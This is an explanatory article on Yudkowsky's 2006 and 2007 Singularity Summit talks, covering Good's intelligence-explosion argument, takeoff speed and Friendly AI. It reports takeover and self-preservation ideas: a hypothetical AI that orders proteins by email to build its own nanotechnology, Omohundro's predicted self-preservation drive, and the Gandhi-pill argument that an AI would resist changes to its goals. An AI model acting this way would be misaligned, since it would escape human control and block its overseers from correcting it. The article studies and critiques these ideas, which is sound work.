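# Yudkowsky's 2006 and 2007 Singularity Summit talks on the intelligence explosion

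## The two conferences and the idea behind the talks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer on artificial intelligence (AI), spoke about the intelligence explosion at the first two Singularity Summits, in May 2006 and September 2007. These California conferences were about the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. The statistician I. J. Good had published the idea in 1965, proposing that a machine able to design better machines would start a self-reinforcing rise in intelligence. Yudkowsky argued that this rise could quickly take a machine well past human intelligence, so people would have to settle its goals before the process began.

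### Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky was 26 at the time of the first Summit. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Palo Alto non-profit that he had co-founded in 2000, according to Fox News' *Scientists Fear Day Computers Become Smarter Than Humans*. The Institute later changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and some pages from the period now carry the newer name, which can confuse readers checking dates.

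He researched what he called Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose goals benefit humans and continue to do so as it changes itself. In a short introduction to the field, Yudkowsky (2007) said his work dealt with "the stability of goals in self-modifying AI". A program that can rewrite itself might also alter or lose the goals its makers gave it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had already tried to say what such an AI should aim at.

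Yudkowsky had also dropped some of his earlier work. His index of his own writings includes a 2002 book chapter on how general intelligence is organised, with a note that he no longer considers its theory useful for building an AI from scratch. The entry lists the book as expected in late 2006, so it was probably written around the time of the first Summit.

The Institute's aims had been changing too. In April 2006, Kip Werking, commenting under Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, quoted pages from the Institute's website that gave its mission as speeding up the arrival of the Singularity. Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director, replied that some of the site was four or five years out of date. He wrote that the Institute intended to find out whether Friendly AI was viable and, if so, to create it. He was not confident that an intelligence explosion would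 turn out well. Werking asked why people who feared a disaster did not spend their efforts on delaying it, and Emerson's replies did not really settle the question. In a San Francisco Chronicle preview that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, Yudkowsky similarly said that the outcome could be very good if people got it right and very bad if they got it wrong.

### The Summit at Stanford, 13 May 2006

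The first Summit was a free one-day event on a Saturday in Stanford Memorial Auditorium. The host was the university's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about the relationships between people and computers, according to the press release that Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. The six co-sponsors included the Singularity Institute, KurzweilAI.net, the Stanford Transhumanist Association and Clarium Capital Management, the hedge fund of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Thiel and Emerson moderated.

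Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out the year before, gave the keynote. The other speakers included the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the novelist Cory Doctorow and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory. The environmental writer Bill McKibben took part from Maine through a life-size 3D display. The release listed a question for most of the speakers, and Yudkowsky's was how people can shape the intelligence explosion for the benefit of humanity. He spoke late in the day. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* places nine speakers before him and only McKibben and a follow-up by Kurzweil after him.

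In a post quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, Kurzweil's publicist wrote that the event had filled more than 1,800 seats and had another 1,000 people on the waiting list. An advance listing, michaelroyames's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006), had put the seating limit at around 1,800. The attendance figure therefore looks like the capacity of the hall, and the publicist had a reason to report a full house.

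Accounts differ on whose event the 2006 summit was. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the organisation's own archive page, credits MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel with founding the conference. But when Fight Aging! called the Institute the principal driving force at the time, Emerson replied that this was only partly accurate and that the summit was a Stanford event organised by the Symbolic Systems Program. According to *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), the Stanford Summit cost $110,000, all of it paid by the Institute and sponsors. Emerson also wrote that Thiel became involved because he was impressed by the Institute's objectives, and especially by Yudkowsky's work.

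### The Summit in San Francisco, 8 and 9 September 2007

Stanford hosted the first Summit, but the Institute organised the second itself, at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Emerson's (2007) announcement, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, gives the theme as "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity" and the price as $50, including lunches. It lists 17 speakers, and many more of them built AI systems for a living than at the first Summit. They included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, Sam Adams of IBM, and the founders of several AI companies. Thiel was master of ceremonies, and Kurzweil joined by video link.

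The fullest press account of the 2007 summit is *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007), by Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the magazine *Reason*. He counted about 600 people, while Fox News reported only "hundreds". The paying audience was thus perhaps a third the size of the free one at Stanford. Even that is approximate, since *Singularity Summit 2008* puts ticket income at $50,000, which would mean 1,000 tickets at $50 each.

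Yudkowsky distinguished the meanings people gave to the word "Singularity" in a talk near the start, and spoke again near the end on the problem of Friendly AI.

### Good's argument of 1965

Both Summits drew on an argument that was already four decades old. Good had worked with Alan Turing on code-breaking during the Second World War. He developed his paper from talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Most of it concerns memory, meaning and the design of artificial neural networks, and the argument about an intelligence explosion takes up a single paragraph. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasons as follows:

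1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

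The third step is stronger than it looks. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than any person, then it should be able to design something better than itself, since it is the best thing people have designed. This supports one round of improvement. Good concludes from it that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, but he does not argue for much of what that conclusion requires.

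One premise of the argument, which Good states openly, is that designing machines is an intellectual task. That is hard to dispute for the design itself, but producing a better machine also takes materials, money and trials. Good expected the right design for the first machine to come from successive approximation, using "speculation, theory, and experiment". A designer that thinks faster than people still has to wait for experiments to finish, unless it can do without them.

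Good's argument also assumes that a smarter designer is a better designer at every step, not only the first. In *The Singularity*, a philosopher's reconstruction of the argument, Chalmers (2010) calls this assumption a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thought denying it was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. A journal then published 26 commentaries on the paper, and in a reply with the same main title, Chalmers expressed mild disappointment that none had focused on the thesis.

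Good's argument depends most on the premise that each improvement makes the next one possible without the gains shrinking too fast. If a machine's first redesign raises its ability by 10 points on some scale, and every later redesign brings half the gain of the one before, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. With a first gain *g* and a constant ratio *r* between one gain and the next, the total approaches *g*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1 and grows without limit when *r* is 1 or more. Good's conclusion does not strictly require endless growth. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.99 in this example raises the ceiling from 20 points to 1,000, which might be enough to leave people far behind. Good's paragraph gives no reason to expect one value of *r* over another.

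Yudkowsky wrote up this question formally only after the Summits, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Its abstract identifies the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself. It adds that there had been very little attempt to deal with Good's thesis formally.

The argument starts only once the first ultraintelligent machine exists. Good addressed how that machine would come about in answer to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, though he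 gave no calculation for the factor of two.

Good forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, according to passages from his paper reproduced on the website organism.earth. That forecast had already failed when Yudkowsky took up the argument in 2006. The failure suggests that Good underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but it doesn't affect his reasoning about what would follow.

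The condition in the last step, that the machine be docile, matters a great deal for what Yudkowsky did with the idea. Good says little about how to ensure it. The quotation on organism.earth ends just before this condition, so it reads as a plain promise. Good was less sure. He estimated that the machine would be worth far more to the world than the economist John Maynard Keynes, whom another writer had valued at 100,000 million pounds at least, but he added that "the sign is uncertain". The Singularity Institute's research programme was largely an attempt to find a method for meeting Good's condition.

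### Terms used in the debate

*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which a system improves its own ability to make further improvements. In Good's paragraph, one machine designs another. By 2006, people usually pictured a single AI rewriting its own source code into successively better versions. Good had considered a similar idea in response to a science fiction story about a machine that refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He pointed out that the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

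A *superintelligence* is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The programme of the 2006 Summit used a similar definition that expressly included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills; *Is the singularity near?* (2006), written by an attendee, reproduces it. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is almost the same, though his definition requires superiority in all intellectual activities.

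*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A *hard* takeoff is fast and a *soft* takeoff is gradual. The title of Kurzweil's Stanford talk was the choice between the two. Good's argument doesn't specify how long each round of improvement takes, so it doesn't settle whether a takeoff would be hard or soft. Two machines could make identical gains per round, with one taking a day per round and the other five years. Predicting a hard takeoff therefore requires a further argument about speed.

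### What survives of the talks

MIRI lists a recording and a transcript for one talk by Yudkowsky in 2006, "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion", and for two in 2007, "Introducing the 'Singularity': Three Major Schools of Thought" and "The Challenge of Friendly AI". MIRI lists no transcript for any other talk from the 2006 Summit.

The recordings are more reliable than the transcripts for Yudkowsky's exact words. MIRI credits volunteers with transcribing its recordings, and some of them divided up Summit talks in 2011 and 2012 in the comments under the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. One volunteer mentioned having reworded a talk by Bostrom to almost a third of its length, and asked whether people wanted more like it.

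MIRI's page also lists a 2007 dialogue with Ray Kurzweil under the names of Yudkowsky, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Nanotech Institute and the sociologist James Hughes. This is probably a mistake, so the entry is weak evidence that Yudkowsky debated Kurzweil on stage. A Hebrew blog post from the month of the Summit, *העתיד קרוב לליבי* (2007), lists two separate downloads, a fifth panel discussion with those three speakers and a dialogue with Kurzweil that names nobody else. Someone seems to have later merged the two entries. The archive page also mistakenly gives two different panels the title "third panel discussion".

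Reports from the time add some detail, mostly for 2007, when Bailey summarised Yudkowsky's arguments and quoted him directly. *Is the singularity near?*, an attendee's account of the 2006 summit, picks out Kurzweil, Hofstadter and Thrun as the valuable speakers and does not mention Yudkowsky. A video of his 2006 talk was online by April 2007, when Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007) linked to it and summarised it. That post also prints a paragraph as "a bit from the speech", but the paragraph is the talk's written abstract, so it is evidence of what Yudkowsky planned to say, not of what he said on stage.

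## The 2006 talk: why an intelligence explosion would matter

At Stanford, Yudkowsky argued that people underestimate what intelligence can do, and so underestimate what a self-improving AI could do to the world. The written abstract of his talk, "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion", and the 2007 summary of the video by Documenting the Coming Singularity together give this argument:

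1. People underrate intelligence because they deal only with other humans.
2. On a scale that includes mice and lizards, the whole human range is narrow.
3. The rise of human intelligence transformed the world.
4. An AI with access to its own source code could make itself smarter, and then use the added intelligence to do so again, as in Good's argument of 1965.
5. This generation is responsible for shaping the result.

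Most of the talk's arguments are about how much an intelligence explosion would matter. Only the narrow range of human intelligence and the self-improving loop are relevant to how fast it would happen, and each needs a further premise to support a conclusion about speed.

### The scale of minds

In everyday talk, intelligence means whatever separates a clever person from a dull one. Yudkowsky asked his audience to picture a much longer scale, starting with the simplest forms of life, on which all people sit close together. His later essay *My Childhood Role Model* describes two diagrams he often drew to make this point in lectures. One shows the everyday scale, which runs from "village idiot" to Einstein. The other places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a line that continues to the right.

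He gave more of the reasoning that summer in a draft book chapter on AI and global risk. In the draft of 31 August, Yudkowsky (2006) distinguished human general intelligence from Spearman's *g*, a statistical factor that psychologists derive from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. *g* describes differences between people, whereas general intelligence, in his sense, is the ability all humans share to handle a wide range of tasks that are beyond other species. He compared *g* to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". He thought people who confuse the two will picture a superhuman AI as very good at chess or abstract mathematics, without imagining that it could also be far better than people at persuasion or long-term strategy.

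Hofstadter disagreed with the diagram at the Summit itself. As Yudkowsky tells it in the essay, Hofstadter looked at the village idiot next to Einstein and said, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky was speechless, all the more because Hofstadter was one of his childhood heroes. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He had known about the idea of a Jupiter-sized brain since he was twelve, so Einstein didn't strike him as an extreme case. But he conceded that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy.

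Hofstadter's remark deserves a better answer than that, because the distance between two minds depends on what the line measures. Yudkowsky's defence was that Einstein and the village idiot have nearly the same brain design, each with a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. In a comment thread that begins *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, one reader pointed out that mice have all of these too. The reader meant this to strengthen Yudkowsky's point, but it also weakens the case for the diagram. If shared parts put two minds close together, then the mouse belongs close to Einstein too, yet it can do almost nothing that he could. Similar design is therefore a poor guide to similar ability. On a line that measured contributions to physics, Einstein would be far to the right of nearly everyone, as Hofstadter wanted. Another reader in the thread doubted that intelligence is a single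 quantity at all.

The narrow range supports a claim about speed only if AI moves along the line at a fairly steady pace. Suppose, for illustration, that the line runs 100 units from a mouse to the least able human adult and another 2 units to Einstein. If AI research took 50 years to cover the first stretch, it would cover the second in one year at the same pace, without any self-improvement. But this holds only if the units measure how hard each stretch is for the people building AI, which comparing brains doesn't establish. Even then, it would show only how quickly AI would pass through the human range, not how far beyond it AI would go.

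### From human history to a self-improving machine

Yudkowsky used human history as evidence that intelligence matters so much. In the abstract he wrote that human general intelligence had "enormously transformed the world" and that people may have seen only the beginning of its effects. In the August chapter he wrote that humans had no great advantage in claws, teeth or armour, and that an observer of the early species would have had little reason to expect tanks. He also thought the view that intelligence is no match for guns or money sounds sensible only to people who forget that both are products of intelligence.

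This is a strong case for the importance of intelligence, but it's less clear how much of the credit belongs to individual brains and how much to language, cooperation and knowledge that builds up over generations. Yudkowsky counted social skills as part of intelligence because they also reside in the brain. This partly answers the objection, though no single brain contains everything a civilisation has learned.

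Human history doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim about speed, and may even count against it. In *My Childhood Role Model* he puts the age of the species at roughly 100,000 years, and for most of that time people changed the world rather slowly. His explanation, in writing from around 2006, was that people learn, practise and use discoveries to make further discoveries, but have never rewritten the brain that does the discovering, which is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. If that is right, we can't learn from human history what happens when a mind can change its own machinery, and the case for speed has to rest on the loop of self-improvement.

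The abstract credits Good with the idea of an AI that redesigns itself, rather than one machine designing another. The difference matters for speed, because a program that edits its own code can try out a change without waiting for anyone to build new hardware. But an AI that can edit its code may not know how to improve it, and the programmers who wrote the first version had the same access. For repeated self-improvement to be fast, the AI has to be better at AI research than those programmers were, and its gains must not shrink too quickly. The abstract contains no argument for either condition.

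Yudkowsky put the point more boldly in a five-minute spoken introduction he wrote for a small conference in 2007. He said that once people can improve intelligence even a little, the process accelerates, like a pen balanced on one end that falls as soon as it tilts. The pen is a clear illustration of an unstable process, but a sceptic would dispute that self-improvement is such a process.

### The missing dates and numbers

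The only date in the abstract is 1965, the year of Good's paper. Neither the abstract nor a blogger's 2007 summary of the video forecasts when a self-improving AI would arrive, or gives a growth rate or a probability. According to the abstract, an intelligence explosion "could" reshape the universe more than all human actions so far. The blogger's summary is less cautious and has Yudkowsky calling intelligence the most powerful force in the universe, though that may be the blogger's phrasing rather than his.

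Other people at the Summit did give dates. In the press release that Yudkowsky had forwarded in April, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human. He expected civilisation to be "billions of times more intelligent" by the 2040s.

Yudkowsky had reasons for leaving such figures out. Ten days before the Summit, a member of the SL4 mailing list asked him what to make of Kurzweil's predictions. Yudkowsky (2006) replied in *Anti-singularity spam* that it would be easier to build an AI than to stop people trying to predict when AI would arrive. His main criticism of *The Singularity Is Near* was that it included "far, far too many details to be true".

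He was drawing on research into the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than a less detailed version of it. In one experiment he described, professional forecasters rated the chance of a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. They gave a higher probability when the question added a Russian invasion of Poland, though an extra condition can't raise it. If a prediction needs ten independent claims to be true and each has a 90% chance, the whole prediction has about a 35% chance. Likewise, "someone will create AI" is more probable than "someone will create AI by reverse-engineering the human brain". Yudkowsky admitted that his criticism required showing that particular details in Kurzweil's book were wrong, and that he hadn't done this.

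His own talk did well by this standard because it committed him to very little, but it was also much harder to test than Kurzweil's predictions. He wrote in the August chapter that people can calculate the annual chance of an asteroid strike from statistics, but have no such statistics for an AI catastrophe. He thought this made AI more worrying.

The lack of a date weakens the last step, where Yudkowsky makes shaping the explosion the responsibility of "this generation". If the first self-improving AI were three centuries away, the job would mostly fall to later generations. To justify starting work, he needed only some reason to think there was a reasonable chance of an early arrival, but the abstract doesn't include one. In the 2007 introduction he was a little more specific, expecting people to start developing technologies that improve on human intelligence "sometime in the next few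 decades".

People might be able to correct an AI's goals during a takeoff that lasted decades, but they would have to get the goals right beforehand if it lasted only days. The case for settling an AI's goals in advance therefore depends heavily on the takeoff being fast, which is the claim the abstract argues for least. Anna Salamon separated these claims more carefully in a 2009 talk for the Singularity Institute. Her four claims were that intelligence can transform the world, that an intelligence explosion might be sudden, that an uncontrolled explosion would kill everyone, and that a controlled one could save them.

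### How people received the talk

The most direct evidence of how anyone at the Summit reacted to Yudkowsky is his own account of Hofstadter's objection. Several attendees wrote about the day without mentioning Yudkowsky.

Dick Lepre, who wrote a blog on macroeconomics, posted an account on Daily Kos a few days later. Besides Kurzweil, the speakers who impressed him were Thrun, Drexler and John Smart, the president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation. Lepre liked Thrun partly because he "had actually done something", which was to build a car that drove itself across the Mojave Desert. Smart seemed to him the only speaker with a comprehensive idea of the subject. Smart was scheduled immediately before Yudkowsky, so Lepre was probably still there for Yudkowsky's talk.

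The attendee who wrote *Is the singularity near?* was less impressed. He thought Kurzweil might be the most rigorous speaker apart from Thrun, but still couldn't see "much 'science' in these ideas". He thought Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed more rigorous discussion. He doesn't single out Yudkowsky for this criticism, but it fits Yudkowsky's talk fairly well. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist on the list of speakers, also left Yudkowsky out of his note the next day, *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006). That omission means less, since the note is only a few lines under a photograph and Jurvetson had just been to four conferences in five days.

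The audience seems to have been wary of the technology. A post in the roundup by Fight Aging! complained that the largest applause went to the speakers with "the most reactionary views", but didn't name them. McKibben, who spoke straight after Yudkowsky and argued against trying to live forever, is an obvious candidate. Lepre was "stunned" by the reactionary attitude of many speakers and listeners, and objected to speakers who feared that Kurzweil's ideas would lead to disaster. Yudkowsky's warning might have appealed to the audience, and might also have been part of what annoyed Lepre.

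Another blogger, LaBlogga (2006), complained in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events* that the speakers thought in isolation, had no common vocabulary and preferred theory to action. Yudkowsky took up the vocabulary problem at the next Summit.

The press paid more attention to the event beforehand than just after it. The San Francisco Chronicle ran a preview, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. When Fight Aging! collected reactions that weekend, it found many blog posts and joked that the mainstream press was still typing up its notes.

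### Hibbard's objection

The most serious criticism of Yudkowsky's position came three days before he spoke. On 10 May Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained that none of the Summit's speakers seemed likely to argue for government regulation of AI. McKibben wanted to ban the new technologies outright, and Kurzweil doubted that any safeguard devised by a lesser intelligence could contain a greater one. Hibbard (2006) wrote in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that Yudkowsky was very clear about the dangers but "equally clear about his contempt for any regulation". Hibbard believed that the Singularity Institute meant to build a friendly AI first and have it take over the world before governments could react, which he considered very unlikely to work. He proposed regulation backed by a broad public movement, like the environmental movement,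 and treaties on intelligent weapons.

Hibbard suggested James Hughes as a speaker. Hughes (2006), replying in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, agreed that people discussing superintelligence had given regulation too little attention. One of his reasons was that moderate rules against hostile or runaway AI would help to head off calls for a complete ban. Hughes was not on the programme at Stanford, but he spoke at the 2007 Summit.

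The word "contempt" was Hibbard's, and he and Yudkowsky had argued about regulation before. In a May 2003 exchange reproduced in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard 2003), Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. Yudkowsky said that no supporter of regulation had yet been able to do so. Hibbard answered that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, and he later drafted a regulation at the Institute's request. According to *SIAI critique*, Hibbard's own page on the dispute, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that a key difference between the two sides was how quickly they expected the Singularity to develop. That makes sense, since legislators and inspectors would have very little time to act in a sudden takeoff.

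Another list member, Jeff Medina, advised Hibbard to send the Summit his questions, and he did so the same afternoon. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the Institute intended to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments had time to react. If not, he wanted to know how anyone but a government could make other developers adopt Yudkowsky's design. The question was fair, because Yudkowsky was about to tell an audience that their generation must shape the intelligence explosion, and a safe design protects nobody if a rival builds an unsafe one first. Yudkowsky wrote to Hibbard on 6 June, but about a different disagreement. His message, *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), explained why his draft chapter had singled out Hibbard's 2001 proposal to build AI that valued expressions of human happiness.

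## The 2007 talks: three meanings of the Singularity and the problem of goals

By 2007 people were using the word "Singularity" for several different predictions. On the morning of 8 September, right after Rodney Brooks's keynote, Yudkowsky spent his first talk at the second Summit distinguishing them. He published a short essay on the same distinctions on 30 September, according to the date on MIRI's blog.

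### Three schools of thought

In the essay, Yudkowsky (2007) gives each school a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim that commits its supporters to much more.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, the futurist Alvin Toffler |
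| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be stranger than most science fiction. | Only a mind at least as smart can predict what a superhuman mind will do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and the rise reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits. | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

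Yudkowsky credits Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, with coining the word "Singularity", which makes the event horizon its original meaning. The name "event horizon" comes from black holes. Nobody outside a black hole can see past its event horizon, and Vinge thought that people could not see past the arrival of a greater intelligence either.

The core claims support one another. If technological progress speeds itself up, people will get the tools for improving intelligence sooner. Minds smarter than ours would make the future hard to imagine, and they would also be better inventors, which would speed up technology further. But a person can accept one core claim without the others. For example, someone could expect AI to arrive slowly and then improve itself quickly.

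The strong claims contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to describe the computers of 2099. Yudkowsky argues that if AI passes human intelligence before then, the forecast conflicts with both of the other strong claims. On the event-horizon view, nobody can guess what the smarter minds will do, and on the intelligence-explosion view, they will cause progress to stop following the old trend. Those two views also contradict each other, because predicting a rapid rise to superintelligence means predicting what happens after the horizon.

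Yudkowsky's own work depends on the strong event-horizon claim being false, because nobody could improve an absolutely unpredictable future by choosing an AI's goals. He illustrates the claim with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves only an equally good player could predict. But a weak player can still predict that Deep Blue will win, and designing a Friendly AI requires predicting the outcome, not each move.

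Bailey's press report quoted Yudkowsky as saying that the schools don't imply or require each other but do support each other, and it mentioned no conflict between them. In *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007*, Orban (2007) noted that the support was between the schools' "cores", and that Yudkowsky said criticism of the "bold thesis" of accelerating change may leave its core untouched. So Yudkowsky did separate modest from ambitious claims on stage, though he may have said "bold" where the essay uses "strong". The argument that the strong claims contradict each other comes from the essay.

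The division works better for claims than for people, because one person can hold more than one of the three views. *Anticipating the singularity* (Wood, 2008) quotes a 1993 paper in which Vinge, the only advocate listed for the event horizon, expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". This is the feedback loop Good described, so Vinge also believed in an intelligence explosion. He also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

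Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste". A fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", annoyed him more. In it, the Singularity is just something huge that nerds believe in, like a religion. He also rejected definitions that had no further implications. An older FAQ defined the Singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, and he asked what would follow from that.

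### A year of thought in 31 seconds

The intelligence-explosion school expects a fast rise in intelligence partly because computer parts work much faster than brain cells. Bailey reports that Yudkowsky compared their speeds on stage and said that a mind running a million times faster could do a year's thinking "every 31 physical seconds". That figure is right, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. At that rate, a century of thought would take about 53 minutes.

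But research takes more than thought. Suppose a project needs nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for experiments. Speeding up thought a millionfold cuts the thinking to 24 seconds, but the experiments still take three months, so the project finishes only four times faster.

In his five-minute introduction in 2007, Yudkowsky described how a fast AI might avoid such delays. The AI works out how proteins fold, emails a DNA sequence to a company that makes proteins to order, and receives the proteins by courier. They assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which builds a better one, and a few days later the AI has its own nanotechnology. He presented this as a hypothetical. It assumes the AI gets its designs right with hardly any of the trials human engineers need.

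Somebody also has to write the first such mind, and Yudkowsky's answer to a question at the Summit suggests that hardware was no longer the main obstacle. According to Orban's notes, he said that a billion operations a second could be enough for an intelligence explosion. Ordinary desktop computers had already passed that speed. But he thought it would take another hundred years' worth of science to write the program for such a small machine.

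He supported this with a calculation by Geordie Rose, the chief technology officer of the quantum computing company D-Wave, about factoring a 75-digit number. Wood quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a 2007 supercomputer running a 1977 method would take ten years, while a 1977 Apple II running a 2007 method would take three. For this problem, thirty years of better methods had therefore produced a greater speedup than thirty years of better machines. If AI is similar, a new idea could suddenly make existing computers sufficient, and the hardware curves that Kurzweil relied on would be little help in predicting when. But factoring is a well-defined problem on which mathematicians can measure every gain, and that wasn't true of general intelligence.

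### The comparison with a chain reaction

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, and some of them split other nuclei. The chain's multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. Yudkowsky applied this to AI in the essay, writing that the feedback loop "goes FOOM" if each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than 1.000 further improvements of similar size.

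Small differences in *k* have large effects:

- **With *k* at 0.99,** one improvement leads to 0.99 more, then 0.99², and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 improvements, and then the chain is over.
- **With *k* at 1.01,** each generation is 1% larger than the last. The thousandth is about 21,000 times the size of the first, and the chain is still growing.

The comparison supports the forecast of a discontinuous gain, a jump in capability much larger than the earlier trend would predict. Researchers might make one more modest advance, like many before it, and get a completely different result because it took *k* past 1. However, one improvement leads to 10 in all when *k* is 0.9, 20 when it is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99, so researchers who measured these totals might have some warning.

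Growth can be slow even when *k* is above 1. At 1.01, the size of a generation doubles about every 70 generations, which takes ten weeks if a generation lasts a day and nearly six years if it lasts a month. Yudkowsky's strong claim therefore includes a second condition, that progress moves to the timescale of transistors instead of neurons. Waiting for experiments could prevent that even if *k* were well above 1.

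The weakest part of the comparison is the assumption that *k* stays above 1. Uranium nuclei are nearly alike, so the millionth splits as easily as the first, but improvements to a mind differ, and a designer will probably find the easy ones early. If *k* starts at 1.01 and falls by 0.0001 with each generation, it reaches 1 after a hundred generations. By then a generation is less than 1.7 times the size of the first, and the chain produces roughly 350 improvements in total before it dies out. Yudkowsky accepted that physical limits would eventually stop the growth, and said that it need not be smoothly exponential. He needed *k* to stay above 1 only until the AI was far beyond human ability, but the essay contains no argument that it would.

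The core claim is much safer, because a feedback loop exists whenever *k* is above zero. Even at 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of two, counting the first. But when Yudkowsky states the core claim, he also calls intelligence enhancement "a classic tipping point", which requires *k* to pass 1, so his wording includes part of the strong claim.

### What goals to give an AI

In his 2007 introduction, Yudkowsky described a space of all possible minds in which all humans occupy one small dot and AIs occupy the rest. He concluded that it makes no sense to ask what "an AI" will do, because the answer depends on which AI people build. According to the listing for a radio interview he gave a week before the Summit, Coast to Coast AM's *Artificial Intelligence & The Singularity* (2007), he expected AIs to be ethical. The listing probably left out a condition, since he also wrote that year that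 an AI might wipe out humanity.

"The Challenge of Friendly AI" was the last individual talk on the programme, going by the order of the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. Bailey doesn't say which of Yudkowsky's talks included the example of the ancient Greeks, but it fits the subject of this one. Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine what values the Greeks would have put into an AI. Such an AI would surely have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights.

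The Greeks in this example take care to build an AI with the values they sincerely hold. It works as they intended, but the result is still terrible by modern standards. Later generations may find some of our values just as bad, so copying today's morality into an AI would repeat the mistake.

Yudkowsky had suggested part of a remedy in his 2006 chapter on AI and global risk, using the example of a programmer who builds an AI to bring about communism. The programmer's choice combines a value, such as wanting people to be happy, with a factual belief that communism will make them happy. An AI given only the value could discover that the belief is false, but an AI whose goal was communism itself would pursue it anyway. Similarly, a Greek who defended slavery because he thought some people were naturally unfit for freedom was making a factual mistake that an AI could correct. It's much less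 clear what the AI should do about Greeks who knew the facts and didn't care about slaves.

The example matters more if an AI keeps the goals it starts with, and Yudkowsky thought that advanced AIs would. On his website, he explains why by imagining a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he can see that he would then kill people, which he doesn't want now. An AI would likewise judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has, and would reject a change that served them badly.

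By the same reasoning, an AI would preserve bad goals as well as good ones. But the reasoning applies only to a mind that can predict the effects of its changes, and an early AI might alter its goals by accident. In a later summary of his views, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky expected a carelessly built AI to improve itself haphazardly, with its values perhaps drifting, until it became skilled enough to make them permanent.

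At the Summit, Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist on the Institute's advisory board, discussed the "nature" of self-improving AI, in the sense of "human nature" (Omohundro 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*). According to Bailey, Omohundro expected such systems to have four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. Self-preservation included protecting the AI's own measure of what it values, which is similar to the argument about Gandhi.

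### Conscience, drift and public control

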